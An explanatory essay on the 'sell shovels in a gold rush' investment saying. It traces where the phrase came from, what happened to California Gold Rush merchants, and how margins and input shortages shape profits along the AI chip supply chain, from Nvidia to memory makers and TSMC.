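# The gold-rush and shovel-seller analogy for AI infrastructure investment, and when it breaks down

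## What the shovel-seller saying claims and where it came from

"In a gold rush, sell shovels" is business advice based on the idea that the diggers take most of the risk, while the storekeeper who equips them earns a steadier living. When many companies chase the same uncertain prize and nobody can tell which will win, investors who follow this advice buy shares in the suppliers that all of those companies need. Such a supplier is a tool seller, a company that sells equipment or inputs to those chasing the prize. Since 2023 investors have applied the advice mostly to artificial intelligence (AI), and above all to Nvidia, the American company whose chips run a large share of the world's AI systems.

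The saying's argument is that a digger pays for the shovel before anyone knows whether there is gold in the ground, so the storekeeper's income doesn't depend on that digger's luck. The storekeeper also sells to everybody. *Gold rush?*, from the illustrated newsletter Sketchplanations, points out that people who sold pans, mules, lodging and whiskey could earn money from both successful and unsuccessful prospectors. Suppose 100 diggers each pay $10 for a shovel that cost the store $6. The store clears $400 before rent and wages, whether five of them strike gold or fifty do.

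MoneyWeek's *Picks and shovels*, a short guide for private investors, turns this into a method. Someone who likes biotechnology but can't judge which experimental drug will work buys shares in a firm that does laboratory work for drug companies. Someone who can't guess which online shop will stay in fashion buys shares in a maker of cardboard boxes, such as the British packaging group DS Smith, which supplied Amazon, Asos and Next.

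### Where the wording comes from

The saying is much younger than the gold rushes. *When everybody is digging for gold* (O'Toole, 2021) investigates the origin of a version often attributed to Mark Twain. Stories about storekeepers getting rich are older. In May 1876, *The General Baptist Magazine* of London reported that Walter Powell, a Melbourne merchant, stayed behind when the rest of the city left for the Australian goldfields, decided to "sell shovels and pickaxes at a premium", and suddenly grew rich.

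Powell was a real person who made a fortune, but good sense during the rush only partly explains it. He sailed to England in 1848 to order goods for an ironmongery business, then joined two partners in a firm that imported and sold hardware, according to Howe's entry in the Australian Dictionary of Biography, *Walter Powell (1822–1868)*. When prospectors found gold in the colony in 1851, he already had a shop and a source of supply in England, which a newcomer would have needed months to arrange.

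O'Toole found no catchphrase version until a century after that magazine piece. In 1977 Jim Winder, who sold do-it-yourself divorce kits in Florida, told the *St. Petersburg Times* that the business was like selling picks and shovels at a gold rush. The investment version appeared in April 1981, when Gavin Dobson of the firm Kemper-Murray Johnstone International told a Louisville newspaper that when everyone is digging, "we like to be (invested) in the pick-and-shovel business". The earliest attribution to Twain O'Toole found dates from 1982, 72 years after Twain's death, and O'Toole judged it spurious.

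The earliest use of the saying that O'Toole reports came from a fund manager 133 years after the California rush began, though older uses may still turn up. The saying is therefore poor evidence of how gold-rush merchants fared, and the merchants' own histories are a better source.

Dobson also applied the advice to investors rather than store owners. Powell owned the store and lived on the difference between what a shovel cost him and what a digger would pay. Dobson's clients owned shares in the seller, so they also had to worry about the share price. A tool seller can stay just as profitable while an investor who paid too much for its shares loses money.

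### Three booms

During the internet boom, the shovel sellers were the makers of network equipment. In *Selling shovels*, a column published on 16 October 2000, Bradner (2000) discussed a special issue of *Fortune* that put the future cost of fast internet access at more than a trillion dollars but contained little on how investors would get the money back. He concluded that it was better to be paid for building the electronics and optics than to have to work out how to repay the investment. This describes the shovel seller's advantage, but it also describes suppliers living on investment that nobody yet knew how to recover.

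The comparison came back in 2017 with cryptocurrencies. People "mine" some of these digital currencies by running computers that race to solve puzzles for new coins, and the graphics chips that Nvidia and its rival AMD designed for video games were good at solving them. In July of that year, King (2017) reported in *Chipmakers Nvidia, AMD Ride Cryptocurrency Wave* that investors were calling the two companies the new sellers of pickaxes. AMD's shares had risen 27 percent in about six weeks and Nvidia's 14 percent. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Sanford C. Bernstein, was unimpressed and said of an earlier surge, "It lasted about a quarter." King also described how, in the bitcoin boom that began in 2013, the puzzles grew too hard for graphics chips and specialised chips took over. Miners then dumped their old cards on the second-hand market, which hurt the price and sales of new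 ones.

People were applying the phrase to AI by the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April Axios (2023) quoted its own correspondent Felix Salmon on the "real money in selling picks and shovels" to people getting into AI. In May Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya called Nvidia the "picks and shovels leader in the A.I. gold rush" (Daniel, 2023, *Nvidia is heading to '$1 trillion and beyond'*). Later that month Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, when Wall Street expected $7.2 billion. The next day Christopher Rolland and Matt Myers of Susquehanna Financial Group wrote that a new gold rush had arrived and that "NVIDIA is selling all the picks and shovels", a line that spread through the Associated Press's *The 'jaw dropping' guidance heard around the world* (2023).

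These analysts were right about sales. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $7 billion. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Buying the shares in May 2023 was still a gamble. Daniel noted that buyers were paying nearly 220 times the company's earnings over the previous twelve months, and that the shares had lost almost 70 percent of their value between November 2021 and October 2022.

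The phrase has since been used more broadly. Fortune (2026) used it in March 2026 to explain why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had escaped most of the public anger about AI. It compared him to the makers of drilling equipment, who escaped the criticism that oil companies drew in the fossil-fuel era. Investors have also lengthened the list of shovel sellers. Shah's *The picks and shovels of AI buildout*, written for the investment research firm Edison, lists the semiconductor companies Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and ASML and the electrical equipment makers Schneider Electric and Eaton.

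### Who sells what to whom

These companies form one chain. Chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, make processors using machines from the Dutch company ASML, while memory makers such as South Korea's SK Hynix supply the chips that hold the data the processors work on. Nvidia and AMD design processors and pay factories like TSMC's to produce them, and Broadcom helps large customers design their own. Server makers, among them the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build the chips into racks of computers. Data-centre owners buy the racks, then house, power and cool them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent or buy that computing power, train models on it and sell the use of the models to companies and the public. At Davos in 2026, Huang described a similar stack as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, and in NVIDIA's *'Largest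 Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* he placed the eventual economic benefit in the top layer. Over the long run, the final users' payments have to cover the costs of all the layers below.

Most companies in the middle of the AI supply chain are both storekeepers and diggers. CoreWeave, a smaller AI cloud company, buys AI chips and rents them out. It is a storekeeper to the AI developers who rent from it, but it is also Nvidia's customer and, like a digger, is betting that it will earn back the price of its tools.

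Those chips are accelerators. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles a varied list of instructions a few at a time. Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying and adding enormous tables of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other's results, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner. The Associated Press cited a 2020 Georgetown University report that put the advantage over CPUs at tens or even thousands of times. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known accelerators, and they are merchant chips, on sale to any buyer. Large buyers also design custom chips, or have them designed, mainly for their own use.

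Gross margin and net income both matter in judging a seller. Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the goods. A store that buys a shovel for $6 and sells it for $10 has a gross margin of 40 percent. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, so on $115.8 billion of sales it spent about $29 billion on making and buying the goods and had about $87 billion left. Net income, which is what remains after other expenses such as research, salaries and taxes, was $65.3 billion.

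Buyers and sellers account differently for capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived equipment and buildings. If a company pays $3 million for servers that it expects to use for five years, it typically charges $600,000 a year against its profits, while the seller counts the whole $3 million as revenue on delivery. If the customer keeps its servers for an extra year, its own accounts for that year barely change, but the seller loses an entire order.

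The biggest capital spenders in AI are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. ComSoc, the communications society of the engineers' body IEEE, reported on its technology blog that these four could spend a combined $660 billion in 2026, much of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia in turn depends on hyperscalers, which accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, compared with $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

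### The railway comparison

In Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson draws a gloomier comparison for the same spending, with the American railways and the banker Jay Cooke. In 1870 Cooke agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific, a line meant to join the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast, in return for a 12 percent commission and $200 of the railway's stock for every $1,000 of bonds. Other financiers wouldn't take the bonds, so Cooke sold them to ordinary savers through up to 1,500 salespeople. By September 1873 he had run out of buyers. His firm went bankrupt, a financial panic followed, and railways failed across the country. The Northern Pacific eventually finished its line.

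A gold digger risks only personal savings, while a railway buys its rails with borrowed money and stops ordering when lenders stop lending, even if the line would prove useful. Thompson sees AI moving toward the railway pattern. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon had raised $194 billion in debt in 2026 by early July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Thompson acknowledges that this may not hurt Nvidia if AI revenue grows fast enough.

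### Four conditions

Go back to the store that cleared $400 from 100 diggers. It will do so again next season only if four things hold.

A shovel-seller keeps a high margin only while shovels stay scarce. If a second store opens and also buys its shovels for $6, competition pushes the price from $10 towards $6, and the margin shrinks even though the diggers buy as many as before. The margin also shrinks if the blacksmith raises the price it charges the store from $6 to $9. For this reason, Maciej Owczarek argues in a 2026 article on AI bottlenecks that the cliché should be more precise. He says the important question is who controls the inputs that nobody can do without, and that Nvidia is only the first of several such companies.

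The store also needs diggers to keep buying. It can withstand one digger's bad luck, but if all 100 come home with nothing, few will be back in spring, and those who do return will already own a shovel. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that people want the tool only for what it produces. Commentary on IBKR Campus, a stockbroker's educational site, calls it irrelevant for now whether AI lives up to the hype, since suppliers will benefit "as long as companies are willing to spend money" on it. That's true, but the argument depends entirely on companies continuing to spend.

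A store that sells shovels on credit gets paid only by diggers who find gold, so it takes on the risk it was supposed to avoid, though its sales figures look just as good in the meantime. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. The Fortune article that compared Nvidia to the suppliers of past booms also mentioned that the company had put billions into the AI industry, with OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners and data-centre companies among the firms it funded.

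Finally, the customers must be unable to make the tool themselves. A lone digger won't build a forge to save $4 on a shovel. But a mining company that needs 100 shovels and can forge them for $6 apiece saves $400, so any forge that costs less than that pays for itself in one season. When a buyer starts making an input it used to purchase, this is called backward integration, and it can take away a store's customers even if the store has no competitor in town. Several buyers of AI chips are large enough to do this. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Anthropic runs its models on both, and Thompson reports that it is now buying TPUs outright for its own data centres.

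## What happened to the merchants of the California Gold Rush

The carpenter James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in California on 24 January 1848. The saying about selling shovels should hold for the gold rush that followed if it holds anywhere. On average it partly does, because people who did something other than dig fared better than the diggers. But sellers of goods lost their high margins within two or three years, while the number of diggers was still rising.

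### Miners and everyone else

The best evidence on average outcomes comes from Clay and Jones's *Migrating to Riches* (2008), which uses records from the 1850 federal census and California's 1852 census to work out who went to California and how they did economically. Miners generally gained little or nothing, while people in other occupations gained a lot.

Miners did badly partly because anyone could join them. In a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), Karen Clay and Gavin Wright studied 52 of the codes that miners wrote for their districts between 1850 and 1852. Every code limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims one miner could hold, and 42 required the holder to keep working or risk losing the claim to a newcomer. These rules kept a miner who struck gold from holding a large area for years. According to National Geographic, miners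 earned about $20 a day in 1848 and less than $8 three years later. They had to recover the cost of getting to California from these earnings. The fare through Panama alone ran from $100 to $300, according to Margo's *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (2000).

Nonminers did well, but the group includes carpenters, teamsters and clerks as well as merchants. Dunn and Siodla (2026), in *Ghost Towns and Big Cities*, interpret the result as a gain for "merchants or other service providers", but a carpenter's good wages don't show what a hardware store earned. People also chose their occupations, and someone who arrived with money or a trade might have prospered anywhere.

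The census is a poor record of shops. In 1850 it recorded people's occupations and the value of any land they owned, but not the stock, debts or profits of their businesses. No individual returns from that year survive for San Francisco, the main trading town, according to the family-history company Ancestry. Clay and Wright note that arrivals in California exceeded the recorded population of 1852 by as much as 50 percent, so many newcomers had probably left by then. The 1852 count misses merchants who went bankrupt and sailed home, as well as miners who gave up and left, so it probably makes both trades look more successful than they were.

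### Samuel Brannan

Samuel Brannan is the storekeeper people usually name to support the saying. He came to California by sea in 1846, leading 238 Mormons, and opened a store at Sutter's Fort in the autumn of 1847, according to PBS's *Samuel Brannan*. Like Walter Powell in Melbourne, he already had a shop when the rush began. When he heard rumours of gold, he bought every available item he thought a miner would need and filled his store and warehouses, according to Trobits's *Samuel Brannan* (2009). In May 1848 he visited the diggings, then went to San Francisco with a bottle of gold and shouted the news in the street. By the middle of June, three-quarters of the town's men had left for the mines.

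Few other people could supply them. That March San Francisco had about 850 inhabitants and twelve mercantile houses, according to the *Annals of San Francisco*, an 1855 history by Frank Soulé, John Gihon and James Nisbet. Shopkeepers who carried their old stock up to the mines raised prices by 500 or 1,000 percent, so a $1 article sold for $6 or $11.

PBS reports that Brannan's store sold as much as $5,000 of goods in a day, while Trobits reports that he earned $36,000 in the first nine weeks. These figures are compatible, because $36,000 over nine weeks averages about $570 a day and $5,000 was a peak. The $5,000 is sales and the $36,000 may be too, so his profit is unclear.

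Brannan's publicity also reached people who wanted to sell things. He published a newspaper, the *California Star*, and according to Clay and Wright, two thousand copies of a special edition had reached Missouri by the end of July. Anyone who read that gold was plentiful in California could infer that shovels were scarce there.

Brannan died poor in 1889, but his store had little to do with it. He had put his money into land, and in the 1850s and 1860s people knew him as the richest man in California. He then built a resort around the hot springs at Calistoga, in the Napa Valley, and a railway to reach it, but the resort was too small to make the railway profitable. His wife divorced him and insisted on a cash settlement, which forced him to sell his property in 1870, a bad year for California's economy. Trobits also blames falling land values, drink and gambling.

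His early sales are good evidence of how much a storekeeper can earn when he has almost the only stock for miles around. His fortune is weaker evidence because much of it was land, and land also contributed to his financial decline some twenty years later.

### The glut of 1850 and 1851

In 1849 almost anything useful was expensive in San Francisco. Soulé, Gihon and Nisbet recalled, in a passage now reprinted as *Monetary Crisis 1850 and Oversupply Crisis of 1851*, that an egg cost a dollar and a pair of boots a hundred. At one point small iron tacks sold for their weight in gold, because the country had hardly any. People needed them because houses had no plaster walls, so they tacked muslin over the wooden partitions.

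Then the ships came in, and by the spring of 1850 people were paving streets with chests of tobacco and filling mud-holes with goods they couldn't sell. Prices that had been well above cost fell nearly as far below it. In 1851 bales of valuable merchandise were sometimes not worth storing, and auctioneers sold whole shiploads for next to nothing. Scarce goods still fetched high prices, but merchants had to guess months ahead which goods would be scarce.

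The three men wrote a few years later and liked a good story, so Margo's figures, which he calculated from newspaper reports of wholesale prices and from army payrolls, are a useful check.

| Year | Wholesale prices (1860 = 100) | Clerk's pay per month | Labourer's pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | 166.1 | $210.33 | $7.17 |
| 1850 | 166.5 | $194.35 | $4.20 |
| 1851 | 99.6 | $173.07 | $3.48 |
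| 1852 | 130.8 | $143.41 | $3.32 |

Prices did collapse, by 40 percent, though the date is less certain. Margo's index puts the collapse a year later than the *Annals* does. Both may be right, because the index averages a limited range of goods over a whole year, and tobacco could have become worthless while other goods held their prices.

Margo's wage data cover civilians who worked at army forts in California, with only 613 observations for white-collar staff from 1847 to 1860. Clerks' pay is still the closest measure in his data of what store workers earned. It fell by 32 percent between 1849 and 1852, while labourers' pay fell by 54 percent. Merchants also employed clerks, so the fall eased their costs a little. Shop workers' earnings fell for much the same reason as the shops' did, because high earnings had attracted other people who could do the same job.

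The number of customers, meanwhile, kept growing. The 1850 census counted about 93,000 people in California, and the state census two years later counted about 264,000. The 1850 count was too low: Clay and Wright report that 1.9 percent of American-born men aged 20 to 40 appear in California in the 1850 records, and that the true share was probably nearer 3.1 percent. If the census missed everyone else at the same rate, the real population in 1850 was about 150,000, and it still grew by about three-quarters in two years. The number of miners and the output of gold both peaked in 1852, after the glut.

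Fewer people arrived by sea in 1851 than in 1850, though still more than 27,000, according to another passage of the *Annals*, *Condition of the City 1851*. By Margo's dating, prices fell during this temporary lull, which probably made the glut worse. But San Francisco was still growing, and probably had more than 30,000 people by the end of 1851.

Merchants worried about losing miners as customers. When California's legislature imposed a $20 monthly licence fee on foreign miners in April 1850, merchants and newspaper editors protested, and the legislature repealed it the following year. Competition from other people selling the same goods was a bigger problem for merchants at the time.

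### Why prices fell while customers multiplied

Most of the merchants' losses came from the delay between hearing of a high price and delivering the goods. Suppose a New York merchant learned in June 1849 that boots were selling for $100 in San Francisco. The news was already old, because even the quick route through Panama took six to eight weeks. The merchant bought boots and shipped them around Cape Horn, which took three to eight months, so they arrived between the autumn and the following spring. Until the first big cargoes arrived, every letter from California still quoted high prices, so the merchant might well have sent a second load. Merchants in other ports were doing the same, and none of them knew how much the others had shipped.

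Suppose 100 diggers want shovels that cost $6 to make and ship, and a shortage has pushed the price to $40. Ten merchants in ten ports each expect to be the only supplier, so each sends 100 shovels. By the time the ships arrive, the number of diggers has tripled to 300, but there are 1,000 shovels on the wharf. After every digger has bought one, 700 are left over. The merchants have already spent the $6, and storage costs them more each month, so they'll accept $3 or even $1 a shovel. If the number of diggers had stayed at 100, 900 shovels would have been left over and the price would still have collapsed.

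Low prices then discourage shippers, and some months later goods run short again. That is probably part of why Margo's price index rose by almost a third in 1852.

Early sellers like Brannan were protected from competition for about as long as it took to ship goods to California, because little else kept rivals out. Any port could ship picks, pans and boots, and a merchant could use a tent at a mining camp as a store. Local workshops could make tools too. On 29 May 1848 the *Californian*, a San Francisco newspaper, complained that people were neglecting everything "but the manufacture of shovels and pickaxes".

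The diggers' methods also changed while the cargoes were at sea. One miner could work a pan alone, but three or four people shared a cradle, a rocking box for washing gravel. In the winter of 1849–50 miners took up the long tom, a bigger version worked by teams of three to six. A merchant who ordered a pan for every digger in the summer of 1849 could find that the diggers had begun to share equipment by the time the pans arrived.

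### Who took the losses

Much of the loss fell on people who never saw California. San Francisco's traders mostly sold goods on commission for distant owners, according to the *Annals*, and the foreign shippers who owned the cargoes suffered enormous losses in 1850 and above all in 1851. For example, if a cargo that cost $3,000 sold at auction for $1,000 and the agent took a 10 percent commission, the agent made $100 and the shipper lost $2,100. When prices fell, agents earned less but didn't lose money on the goods. Agents and auctioneers therefore had something like the steady living that the saying attributes to storekeepers, while the shippers took financial risks much like the diggers'.

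Local merchants who traded with their own money also risked losses. In the winter of 1849–50 San Franciscans speculated heavily in goods and land, and when prices fell, many people thought to be wealthy went bankrupt. Some of the city's largest firms had to sign their property over to creditors. On 7 September 1850 the banker Henry Naglee suspended payments, and frightened depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks. Fire had also ruined some of these people, so the glut can't explain all the failures of 1850. Three great fires between December 1849 and June 1850 burned about 650 buildings and cost between $7 million and $9 million, according to PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection*.

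Bankruptcies were still common several years later. PCGS reports 77 in 1854 and 197 in 1855, with debts in 1855 of more than $8 million, or about $41,000 per bankruptcy. These totals don't give a failure rate for merchants, because they don't separate merchants from other bankrupts or show how many firms were in business. Decker's *Fortunes and Failures* (1978) covers the careers of the city's white-collar workers, beginning with what he calls the pioneer merchants, and is a better starting point for estimating a single merchant's odds.

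The failures of 1855 also had different causes from those of 1850. On 23 February 1855 depositors ran on the banks again, and Page, Bacon & Co. and Adams & Co. were among those that failed. California's gold output had been falling gradually since 1852. A merchant who had survived the glut, when there were plenty of customers but far too many goods, could still fail in 1855 because customers had less gold to spend.

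## Finding which seller holds the scarce input

San Francisco's merchants lost their high margins because anyone who could charter a ship could sell the same goods. An AI supplier is safer than they were only if its customers would struggle to find a substitute. Investors can't judge this from the fact that a company sells tools, because nearly every company in the AI chain does. Some keep most of what their customers pay, while others keep less than a tenth.

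### Why some suppliers keep more than others

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) asks why companies that introduce a successful new product often earn less from it than their imitators do. One of its cases is EMI, a British electronics and music company that brought the CT scanner, a machine that builds X-ray images of slices of the body, to the American market in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business two years later. Competitors could copy the machine, and hospitals also needed training and servicing, which an established medical equipment supplier such as General Electric was better placed to provide.

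Teece called these other requirements complementary assets, meaning what else customers need for a product to be useful. He argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary asset that is hardest to get. An asset that dozens of firms can supply earns an ordinary return, even if customers need it.

Suppose a shovel needs a blade and a handle, and a digger will pay $20 for the complete tool. Five blacksmiths can each make the blade for $4, but only one carpenter can make the handle, which costs $2 to make. The smiths undercut each other until a blade costs little more than $4, so the carpenter can charge nearly $16 for the handle. If a second carpenter arrives, the price of a handle falls towards $2 and the digger pays about $6 for the same shovel.

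Companies can also influence where the shortage falls. In *Benefiting from Innovation* (2006), Michael Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier argued that a firm gains by encouraging competition among the makers of every other part while keeping its own part hard to replace. Economists often call such a part a bottleneck. In the best-known example, IBM bought the processor for its 1981 personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other companies soon copied the machine and competed on price, while nearly all of them kept buying from the same two suppliers.

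Nvidia has pursued both halves of this strategy. Programmers write for its chips using its own software platform, CUDA, so customers who switch to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest their programs. Nvidia also sells more of the machine than it used to, including central processors and networking. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, finance chief Colette Kress put its potential sales per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $18 billion for the Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion for the next generation, Blackwell, and $40 billion for the newest, Vera Rubin.

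### Margins along the chain

Gross margin is a rough measure of how badly a company's customers need that particular company. The figures below come from the companies' results for quarters ending in autumn 2025, about a year before Nvidia's latest quarter.

| Layer | Company | Quarter ended | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | TSMC | September 2025 | 59.5% |
| Memory | SK Hynix | September 2025 | 57% |
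| Memory | Micron | November 2025 | 56% |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Accelerators and other processors | AMD | September 2025 | 52% |
| Servers | Dell | October 2025 | about 21% |
| Servers | Supermicro | September 2025 | 9.3% |
| AI cloud | CoreWeave | September 2025 | about 73%, before most of the cost of its chips |

Margins have changed since then, most of all in memory. In December 2025, the American memory maker Micron was already forecasting a margin of about 68 percent for its next quarter, and memory prices kept climbing through 2026. Judging any of these companies today requires its latest quarterly results.

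The server makers are like the five blacksmiths. Data-centre owners can't do without servers, but several companies can assemble them, and the most expensive parts come from someone else. Dell's 21 percent margin also covers ordinary PCs and storage, so Supermicro is the better guide to the margin on assembling AI servers. A thin margin leaves little protection against rising costs. If Supermicro sells a server for $100, it spends about $91 on it and keeps $9. A 5 percent rise in costs that it can't pass on would take about half of that $9. The same rise would take $1.25 of the $75 that Nvidia keeps on $100 of sales.

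CoreWeave's gross margin looks like Nvidia's because it leaves out most of the depreciation on the company's accelerators, which is an AI cloud's largest expense. CoreWeave's operating profit that quarter was about 4 percent of revenue, roughly $52 million, and the company owed around $310 million in interest. For a company that rents out expensive equipment, operating profit after depreciation is the figure to compare.

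TSMC's margin was lower than Nvidia's, though Nvidia would find TSMC very hard to replace. TSMC owns its factories and counts their depreciation as a cost of making chips, while Nvidia pays others to make its chips. A company may also charge less than it could to keep its customers loyal. The table is therefore a poor ranking of how hard each company is to replace, but it separates the server makers from the companies above them in the supply chain.

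### How memory prices are squeezing Nvidia

Nvidia's margin has barely changed so far. The company reported 75.0 percent for the quarter to July 2026 and 74.8 percent for the quarter to 25 October, when revenue rose 20 percent to $115.8 billion. Its forecast for the following quarter, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, is 71 to 72 percent on revenue of about $130 billion.

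On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress warned of rising input costs and said the company was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies. It did so for three quarters, but in August 2026 she lowered the margin forecast, citing "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Memory prices were higher than Nvidia had expected and due to rise further in 2027. Jensen Huang described the decision as ripping off a plaster after a period of absorbing higher costs (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*).

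Kress spoke of component costs in general and named only memory, without giving a figure for its share of the fall. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributed the decline to memory prices. Some of it may come from the change in what Nvidia sells. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, linked the small dip in October to complete racks, which combine processors with memory and networking parts that have different cost structures. Memory is probably the main cause, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed enough to calculate its exact share.

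On $100 of sales at a 75 percent margin, Nvidia spends $25. Suppose $10 of this is memory. A 35 percent rise in memory prices would then add $3.50 to the cost and, if Nvidia kept its own prices the same, cut its margin to 71.5 percent, the middle of its forecast range. The $10 is only an assumption. If memory were $7 of the cost, its price would have to rise 50 percent to cut the margin as much, and if it were $14, a 25 percent rise would be enough.

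If Nvidia passes on the increase and charges $103.50, it again keeps $75 on each sale, the same as before memory prices rose. Its margin recovers only to about 72.5 percent, however, because $75 is a smaller share of a higher price. To get back to 75 percent, it would have to charge $114. Kress expects a margin of 72 to 73 percent in Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, once price increases already agreed take effect. At that margin, Nvidia could still be earning as much per unit as it did before memory prices rose.

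Actual price rises may be bigger. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reported that customers had received notice of AI server price increases, in some cases above 15 percent. If Nvidia raised all its prices by 15 percent and its margin was still 72.5 percent, memory costs in the same example would have to be up by about two-thirds.

In the meantime the squeeze lowers Nvidia's gross profit. Sales of $130 billion would leave about $97 billion after direct costs at October's margin, but $93 billion at 71.5 percent. That is more than October's $87 billion, but the quarter has an extra week. Gross profit per week would fall to about $6.6 billion, from $6.7 billion in the October quarter, even though weekly sales would be some 4 percent higher. Nvidia often beats its forecasts, as it did in October, when it had predicted a margin of 74 percent. And 71 to 72 percent is close to the 72.4 percent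 it earned in the quarter to July 2025, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

Kress tried to reassure investors in August by arguing that memory is scarce largely because of the AI boom, which also drives Nvidia's sales. She is right about the cause, but memory makers that raise prices in a boom collect part of what Nvidia's customers pay. Nvidia had been the only seller of a scarce input, and memory makers now sell a second one.

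### How long each shortage can last

Nvidia expects its supply to fall short of demand at least until January 2028. In August its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but Kress thought Nvidia could supply enough for growth of only about 70 percent. By November she had raised that to 75 percent, partly because suppliers were providing more, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call.

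Prices for used equipment suggest the same thing. Kress said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which first went on sale in 2022, were paying up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch. She has an interest in telling investors this, but if it's accurate, accelerators of any age are scarce. The extra rent goes to the AI clouds and other owners, since Nvidia has already sold them the chips.

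Memory is in short supply partly because factories take years to build. Micron broke ground on a new one in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022, and in late 2025 it expected the first output in mid-2027. This shortage can therefore last much longer than San Francisco's did. It can still end in the same kind of glut, because each memory maker decides to build without knowing how much its rivals will build, and the new supply arrives years later, whether or not demand has held up.

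The industry has been through this many times. Micron's gross margin was 45 percent in its financial year to September 2022. Customers then had too much memory and cut their orders. Micron's sales halved, and its margin fell to minus 9 percent the next year, partly because it had to write down the value of unsold stock. By November 2025 the margin had risen to 56 percent. An investor who judged Micron by its latest margin in 2022 would have been badly wrong, and an investor who does so now could make the same mistake.

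TSMC had a much milder downturn, with a gross margin of about 54 percent in 2023 while memory makers lost money. Ordinary memory follows common standards, so a buyer can switch between SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron when one is cheaper. A processor designed for TSMC's factories needs substantial redesign before Samsung or Intel can make it. The stacked high-speed memory used in accelerators falls in between, because an accelerator designer has to test and approve each supplier's version.

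How scarce Nvidia's chips are depends partly on its rivals. AMD is the largest other seller of merchant accelerators, and in the quarter to September 2025 its whole data-centre business, including central processors, had sales of $4.3 billion, about a twelfth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts' worth of accelerators, with the first due in the second half of 2026. It also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the purchases went ahead and other targets, including some for the share price, were met. The deal showed that a large AI developer was willing to use AMD's chips, and how much AMD would give up to win such a customer.

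AMD can't do much about the other shortages, because it buys from TSMC and the same memory makers as Nvidia. While those inputs are scarce, AMD's output is limited too, however attractive its chips are. Some of Nvidia's current pricing power may therefore come from shortages at its suppliers, because they also hold back its rivals. When memory and factory capacity catch up, Nvidia's costs should fall, but customers will also find it easier to buy elsewhere. The same applies to custom chips, which depend on the same suppliers.

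The first sign of this would probably be a price cut. In November Kress said she was confident in Nvidia's pricing but didn't rule out adjusting it as competition changed. A fall in margin caused by lower selling prices, while component costs were steady or falling, would mean that customers had found a better alternative, whereas a fall caused by costlier memory would not.

### Whether users end up with the gain

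The investor Jerry Neumann is more pessimistic about the whole chain in *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025). He compares AI to the shipping container, which made it far cheaper to move goods. Because everyone could see the benefit coming, shipping lines rushed to invest, and competition led them to give up most of the savings in lower freight rates. The gains went to companies that used cheap shipping to change how they made and sold things, and eventually to their customers. Neumann expects much the same from AI, so he would look for profits among the companies that use it well.

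Some historical evidence supports his view. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Nvidia's profits look very large by that standard. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the October quarter, an annual rate of about $260 billion. If that were 2.2 percent of the annual benefit from AI, the benefit would be about $12 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the world's output. The comparison is crude, since Nordhaus measured benefits over many years and Nvidia's customers are buying equipment for benefits they expect later. It suggests that Nvidia is either keeping an unusually large share of the benefit or collecting its share early.

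Users already appear to be benefiting. Kress said in November that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI developers charge for their models, had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. Rents for the chips that produce tokens rose over the same period. Newer chips and better software get more work out of each machine, so AI has so far been able to get cheaper for users while equipment prices stay high.

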